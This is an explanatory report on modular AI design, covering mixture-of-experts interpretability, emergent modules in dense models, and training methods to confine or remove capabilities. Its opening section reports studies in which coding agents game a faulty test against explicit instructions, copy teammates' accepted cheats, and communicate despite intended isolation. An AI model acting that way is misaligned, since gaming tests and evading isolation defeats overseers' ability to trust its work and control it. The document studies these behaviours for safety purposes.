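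### When agents copy one another

If a check accepts bad work, other agents may learn from that work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered the plans before collecting data. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

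When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show which submissions the tests had accepted. Among agents that saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw a record containing only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) then cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and shows them a method that works, so rejecting it removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting rejected work from the record, or letting only the reviewer see it, might therefore protect a team better than labelling it as rejected.

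Results from agents that had seen no cheat support the explanation based on permission. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Only 32% did so among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. A narrow interface like this can lose information that the next module needs, but here it also prevented most of the carryover.

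Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

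Warnings helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. Vaid mentions a separate study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so a hospital could not assume that one company's models are always safer.

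These rates may be much higher than in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest code could not pass. However, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind account of 100 maths agents in which an exploit that nobody had planted spread through a shared library, although some of the agents objected.

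Keeping agents apart would prevent this kind of copying, but only if they have no way to communicate. According to Redwood Research, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate fully from one another communicated anyway in July 2026. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their individual members. Being able to test each module alone is one of the main attractions of a modular design, but such tests would not have revealed the jump from 7% to 94% in Vaid's experiments.

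## Whether a modular system is easier to understand

Testing modules individually can miss how they will behave together, but a modular design might still help staff find out afterwards why the group gave a bad answer. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that dividing an agent into components makes its behaviour easier to interpret and gives clearer boundaries for control, though whether that is true depends on what "interpret" means.

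Suppose the second hospital's system wrongly warns a doctor against an antibiotic. Staff may want to investigate in three ways, and a system can allow any one of them without the others. The first is to read the messages between the modules, which would show that the records system sent a creatinine level of 150. The second is to locate the function responsible. If staff switch off the drug checker and the warning disappears, the warning depended on the checker. The third is to explain the computation by tracing how the checker got from 150 to a warning.

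| Scale | Can people read the messages? | Can people locate a function in one part? | Can people explain the computation inside a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | Yes, if they are text or structured data | Yes, by design | No more than in any other network |
| Experts joined into one model | No, they are vectors | Partly, since each expert has its own training data but shares some layers | No more than in any other network |
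| Parts of one network | No, they are vectors | Only if training produces separable parts | Perhaps, if the parts are simpler than the whole |

The hypothesis promises most at the scale of separate systems. Most of the experiments, however, look inside single networks.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

A network's computations are hard to explain mainly because many of its neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one.

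Polysemantic neurons let a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. With two neurons, a network could represent "kidney" with one and "bracket" with the other. To add "Tuesday," it can give each concept a direction 120 degrees from the other two. The first neuron's activation is then 1 for "kidney" and −0.5 for both "bracket" and "Tuesday," while the second's is 0 for "kidney," 0.87 for "bracket" and −0.87 for "Tuesday." Neither neuron has a single meaning, but the network can still distinguish the concepts as long as they rarely occur together. Researchers call this *superposition*. They can train additional networks to separate the concepts, but doing so for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute.

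An expert in a mixture sees only some of the tokens, so it might have fewer concepts to represent. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using tiny networks that had to compress 100 made-up features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The dense network had all 20 numbers in one block, while the mixtures divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts used less superposition, because features in different experts cannot interfere with one another.

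The dense network still recovered the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though this gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Superposition is useful to a network, so avoiding it can reduce accuracy. In a separate test with ordinary starting values, 461 out of 1,000 experts failed to represent any feature cleanly. Less superposition also does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, since a concept can have its own direction that spans several neurons.

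### Probing the experts in real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, some dense and some mixtures. They used *k-sparse probing*, which measures how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. For each neuron *j*, with activation *h*ⱼ, they calculated

*a*ⱼ = | average *h*ⱼ when the concept is present − average *h*ⱼ when it is absent |

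They then picked the *k* neurons with the largest values and trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those alone. Suppose the concept is "closing bracket," and one neuron averages 3.0 on closing brackets and 0.2 on everything else. Its value is the difference, 2.8, and that neuron may be enough to detect the concept by itself. If the classifier needs 30 neurons, the network has spread the concept across them.

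The 58 concepts came from grammar, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Each had 5,000 sample tokens, half of them examples of the concept. The mixtures' best experts often scored nearly as well with a single neuron as with many, while dense models did much worse with just one. OLMoE, a mixture with 7 billion parameters of which 1 billion are active, scored higher than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models with sparser routing also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

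The design may favour the mixtures, however. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of a dense model with the best expert anywhere in a mixture. A dense model with 32 layers has 32 candidates, but a mixture with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024, so its best candidate is more likely to score well by chance.

Each expert was also tested on fewer tokens than a dense layer, because the researchers kept only the tokens that the router sent to it. If an expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens and a quarter of those are for testing, it is tested on about 156 tokens. If every expert and dense layer had a true accuracy of 90%, the highest score among 1,024 experts would be about 97% by chance, while the highest among 32 dense layers, with 1,250 test tokens each, would be about 92%. This assumes that the same tokens were used to choose the best expert or layer and to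 score it. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing.

Using only routed tokens can also make the test too easy. The samples start out evenly split, but a router might send an expert 95 closing brackets for every five other tokens. Unless the researchers rebalanced the samples, a classifier that always answered "closing bracket" would then get an F1 score of 0.97 without using the neurons. Herbst and colleagues chose this filter to measure what an expert represents on the text it handles, but the result may reflect the router's sorting more than the clarity of the neurons.

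The same doubt applies to the trend with sparser routing, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to search and Mixtral has 256. The finding may well be right, because the toy network results support it without any search for the best expert. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as the mixture has experts, and search those groups too.

### What single experts do

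If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only related tokens, a short description might cover the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tried this on every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the model's internal vector the most, measured as

strength = router's weight × length of the expert's output vector

A language model read those passages and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's job. A second model had to use the description to tell passages that activated the expert from those that activated its neighbours. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

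The experts' tasks were narrow. One expert completed chemical word endings such as "-amine," another closed brackets in LaTeX, and another handled the names of Iranian provinces and counties. Only a few, such as one used mostly for patents and legal documents, resembled subject specialists. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in specific tasks rather than whole subjects.

Their numerical evidence for this is less convincing than their examples. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and found that, in late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups. But splitting broad groups into finer ones can raise this kind of score and never lower it, so part of the difference is automatic.

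To test the descriptions further, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 of OLMoE's experts. In "the elephant in the room," for example, the expert should activate on "the" and promote "room." In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so the average expert is left out 87.5% of the time anyway.

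These experiments measured what an expert contributes, but did not test how the model performs without it. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this by removing experts from Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for a language or skill, and recorded what they expected to happen before switching any off. A family counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts, and if the worst damage elsewhere was at most a third of the damage to its own language or skill. The strict version of the rule also allowed for sampling error.

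| Family | Rise in loss on its own text | Largest rise elsewhere | Passes the basic rule | Passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (maths) | Barely fails | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | not given | No | No |

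Removing the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The maths result depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues counted correct answers instead of measuring perplexity, removing the maths family lowered scores by 16 points on maths problems and 11 on general reasoning, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. They suggest that a language with its own script is easy to separate, while skills such as maths and coding share parts of the model.

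This result comes from one model, and the method may have missed some modules. Salomone and colleagues appear to have switched off the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. Families chosen layer by layer might separate better. They checked the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it found the expected groups, but they checked only which experts the router used, not what happened when those experts were switched off.

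Both studies suggest that a hospital would struggle to find which part of a model handles drug interactions. People may be able to describe individual experts, but knowledge of a subject is probably spread over many of them, including the few that serve every subject.

### Single models that divide themselves

Dense models also develop specialised parts, although they have no experts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain.

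Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are," and "The key on the table" with "is." Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance as

importance = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between "key" and "keys" and affects the choice of verb. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

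The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then had the model work on one task while they replaced the activations of the neurons important for another. The replacement values came from the alternative prompt for the task the model was working on. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The separation was clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference could be due to chance.

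The pattern does not seem to come from shared vocabulary, because grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. GPT-2, a small, early model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in size and training, so this comparison can't show that ability alone explains the difference.

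These results support part of the modularity hypothesis. The models developed this division without being designed or rewarded for it, so it probably helps them learn. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep one kind of reasoning from disturbing another, and keep new learning about physics, for example, from overwriting what the model knows about people. Mahowald and colleagues had also expected that a capable model would need separate mechanisms for language and thought.

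But the same results weaken the case for building modules. If a single network divides itself when that is useful, designers may gain little by imposing a division and could choose a worse one. Han and colleagues did not test whether models with a clearer division perform better, so the division could be a by-product of learning from varied text.

### Why these parts do not come out cleanly

The top 0.1% of neurons are the most specialised, and the domains looked less separate when Han and colleagues included more neurons. The table gives overlaps for all six models but accuracy losses only for Qwen2.5-32B.

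| Neurons included | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within a domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Removing a skill thoroughly requires removing many neurons, which also does a lot of damage to other skills. Even the 3.0% overlap between tasks from different domains is about 60 times what chance would produce, since two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%.

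The large drops in accuracy also depend on how the researchers changed the neurons. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt gives the model misleading information, which pushes it towards the wrong answer, whereas setting the neuron to zero only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy by 6.2 points instead of 32.9 within formal reasoning, and by 3.7 instead of 14.9 within physical reasoning. Most of the skill survived, so other neurons must be able to support it, and people can find where a skill is concentrated without being able to delete it.

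A skill may also have a clear location that does not match any set of neurons. Suppose one neuron carries grammar plus meaning and another carries grammar minus meaning. Adding the two gives grammar alone, and subtracting them gives meaning alone, but deleting either neuron damages both skills. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) searched for such combinations in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On one measure of how well GPT-2 XL separates grammar from meaning, sorting neurons into groups scored 0.33, while grouping combinations of neurons instead scored up to 0.94. Software can remove such a combination once people have found it.

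### Training for parts that people can find

Instead of searching for modules in a finished model, developers can encourage them during training. One approach works on the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a map of neurons joined by connections of different strengths. They divided the neurons into groups and calculated

cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group ÷ total connection strength of its neurons)

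where a connection inside a group counts twice, once for each neuron it joins. If the connections inside a group have a total strength of 9 and those leaving it have a total strength of 2, the group adds 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. A low total means that the network falls into nearly separate groups. All the large image classifiers they tested had lower totals than at least 99 of 100 versions with shuffled connections, so ordinary training had already produced some grouping. Adding a penalty for high totals strengthened the grouping with little loss of accuracy, but only in a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The measure also ignores what the groups do.

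Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, borrowed an idea from the brain, where long connections are costly. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, gives every neuron a position and minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (length of connection × strength of connection)

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The program also swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the connections. In one test, a network had to calculate two formulas from four inputs, and each formula used a different pair of inputs. It split into two separate halves that people could see in a drawing of the connections.

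Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a third more errors. On one of the formula tasks, the loss rose about tenfold, though it stayed small. Nainani (2024) found in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that software could pick out the neurons behind a behaviour faster after this kind of training, again in a small digit-reading network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the idea to reinforcement learning.

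Designers can also decide in advance what the parts should be. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided each layer of an existing language model into four experts modelled on brain networks, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. After further training, the model matched or outperformed comparable models on maths and reasoning tests, and removing an expert substantially lowered its scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the experts with tests that neuroscientists use to find these networks in people. The tests for language and logic identified the right experts, but the test for social reasoning did not, which they attribute to a small dataset. *CORTEX* (2026) forms shared and specialised modules inside a dense model without changing its architecture, and also reports a lower loss.

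### Confining a capability so that it can be removed

A developer might want to remove what a model knows about dangerous biology while keeping the rest. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling which parameters each training example can change. If every example about a subject changes only one region of the network, the developer can later delete that region.

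In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and tested it on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model. They reserved some neurons and attention components in every layer for biology, then treated three kinds of text differently.

1. On articles clearly about biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the biology parameters change.
2. On articles clearly about something else, the biology parameters are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
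3. On articles with an uncertain label, the model trains as usual.

At the end, the developer permanently sets the biology parameters to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because it reinforces itself. When an unlabelled article about enzymes comes up, the biology parameters already contribute much of the prediction, so they also receive most of the corrections. Filtering biology articles out of the training data lacks this protection, because any article that the filter misses trains the whole model.

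The model with its biology parameters removed had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data that performed equally well on other subjects. Training took about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. The removal was also hard to reverse, since relearning the subject took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge was suppressed after ordinary training. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the wrong parameters in larger models.

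Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues took this further with a method called GRAM (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Every layer has a large core module and several small modules, one for each category of sensitive knowledge. Labels on the training data determine which modules an example can change, so there is no router to learn the division. The operator switches on only the modules each user is allowed to use. Four categories give 16 possible combinations, so one GRAM model could replace 16 separately trained models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its products.

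| Method | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on connections between groups (Filan and colleagues) | Three layers of 64 neurons | Little accuracy lost |
| Brain-inspired modular training (Liu and colleagues) | Small networks | Up to half a point of accuracy, and higher loss on formulas |
| Confining biology to chosen parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | 6% more compute |
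| GRAM (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*) | 5 billion parameters | Performs roughly like separately filtered models |
| A pool of experts for each document (*EMO*) | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active | Scores close to those of a standard mixture |

The downsides are modest, but leading open models are now more than 100 times as large as the largest of these models. The methods also help people locate a function but not explain it. A developer who switches off GRAM's biology module knows where the model stores its knowledge of biology, but not how the module uses it.

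### Understanding the parts and the whole

Filan and colleagues write that modularity is attractive because people could study each module and combine the results to understand the entire system. The main objection is that combining the results may not explain the entire system, because its behaviour also depends on how the modules interact.

For example, one of Liu and colleagues' networks learned to add two numbers on a "clock" with 59 positions, and it formed three visible modules. It was always right with all three, but removing one cut its accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which module was missing. Judging each module by the accuracy lost without it would credit the three with 85, 71 and 66 percentage points. These add up to 222, although the network can score only 100. Each module probably supplies partial evidence that is of little use until the network adds it to the others'.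 Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a majority vote, but a simple majority among three would usually survive the loss of one voter.

The number of possible interactions between experts also grows very quickly. A layer that uses eight of its 64 experts can choose them in 4.4 billion ways, so even a perfect description of every expert would not cover most of the layer's behaviour. Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts, and recommend checking labels by removing the experts they describe.

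The creatinine mix-up illustrates the same point for separate systems. Each module did its own job correctly, so staff could understand both completely and still miss the fault if they studied them one at a time.

The best reply is that interfaces let people observe a system and intervene in it. Staff who read the message between the two modules could spot the mix-up. They could also change a message and run the system again. If correcting the kidney figure changes the recommended dose but replacing the X-ray report does not, they know which message mattered. Han and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on neurons, but the layers they studied in Qwen2.5-32B have about 1.8 million neurons, while the hospital's orchestrator receives three messages. Testing every combination of original and corrected messages takes eight runs, which is enough to show any interactions between messages.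 With 20 messages, it would take about a million runs, so staff would have to choose which to try.

This reply depends on messages that people can read and edit, so it is much weaker when modules exchange vectors. It also leaves the orchestrator unexplained. Staff can learn that the kidney figure changed the answer, but the reasoning that connects the two happens inside a general model that is as hard to understand as the one in the first hospital.

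The first hospital could ask its single model to write out its findings before answering, which would give staff something similar to read. But that model still has the X-ray, so its answer may rest on details missing from the findings, or may not depend on the findings at all. In the second hospital, the orchestrator has only the report. It can miss a faint shadow that the report omits, but staff can rule out anything in the image that the report does not mention as a basis for its answer.
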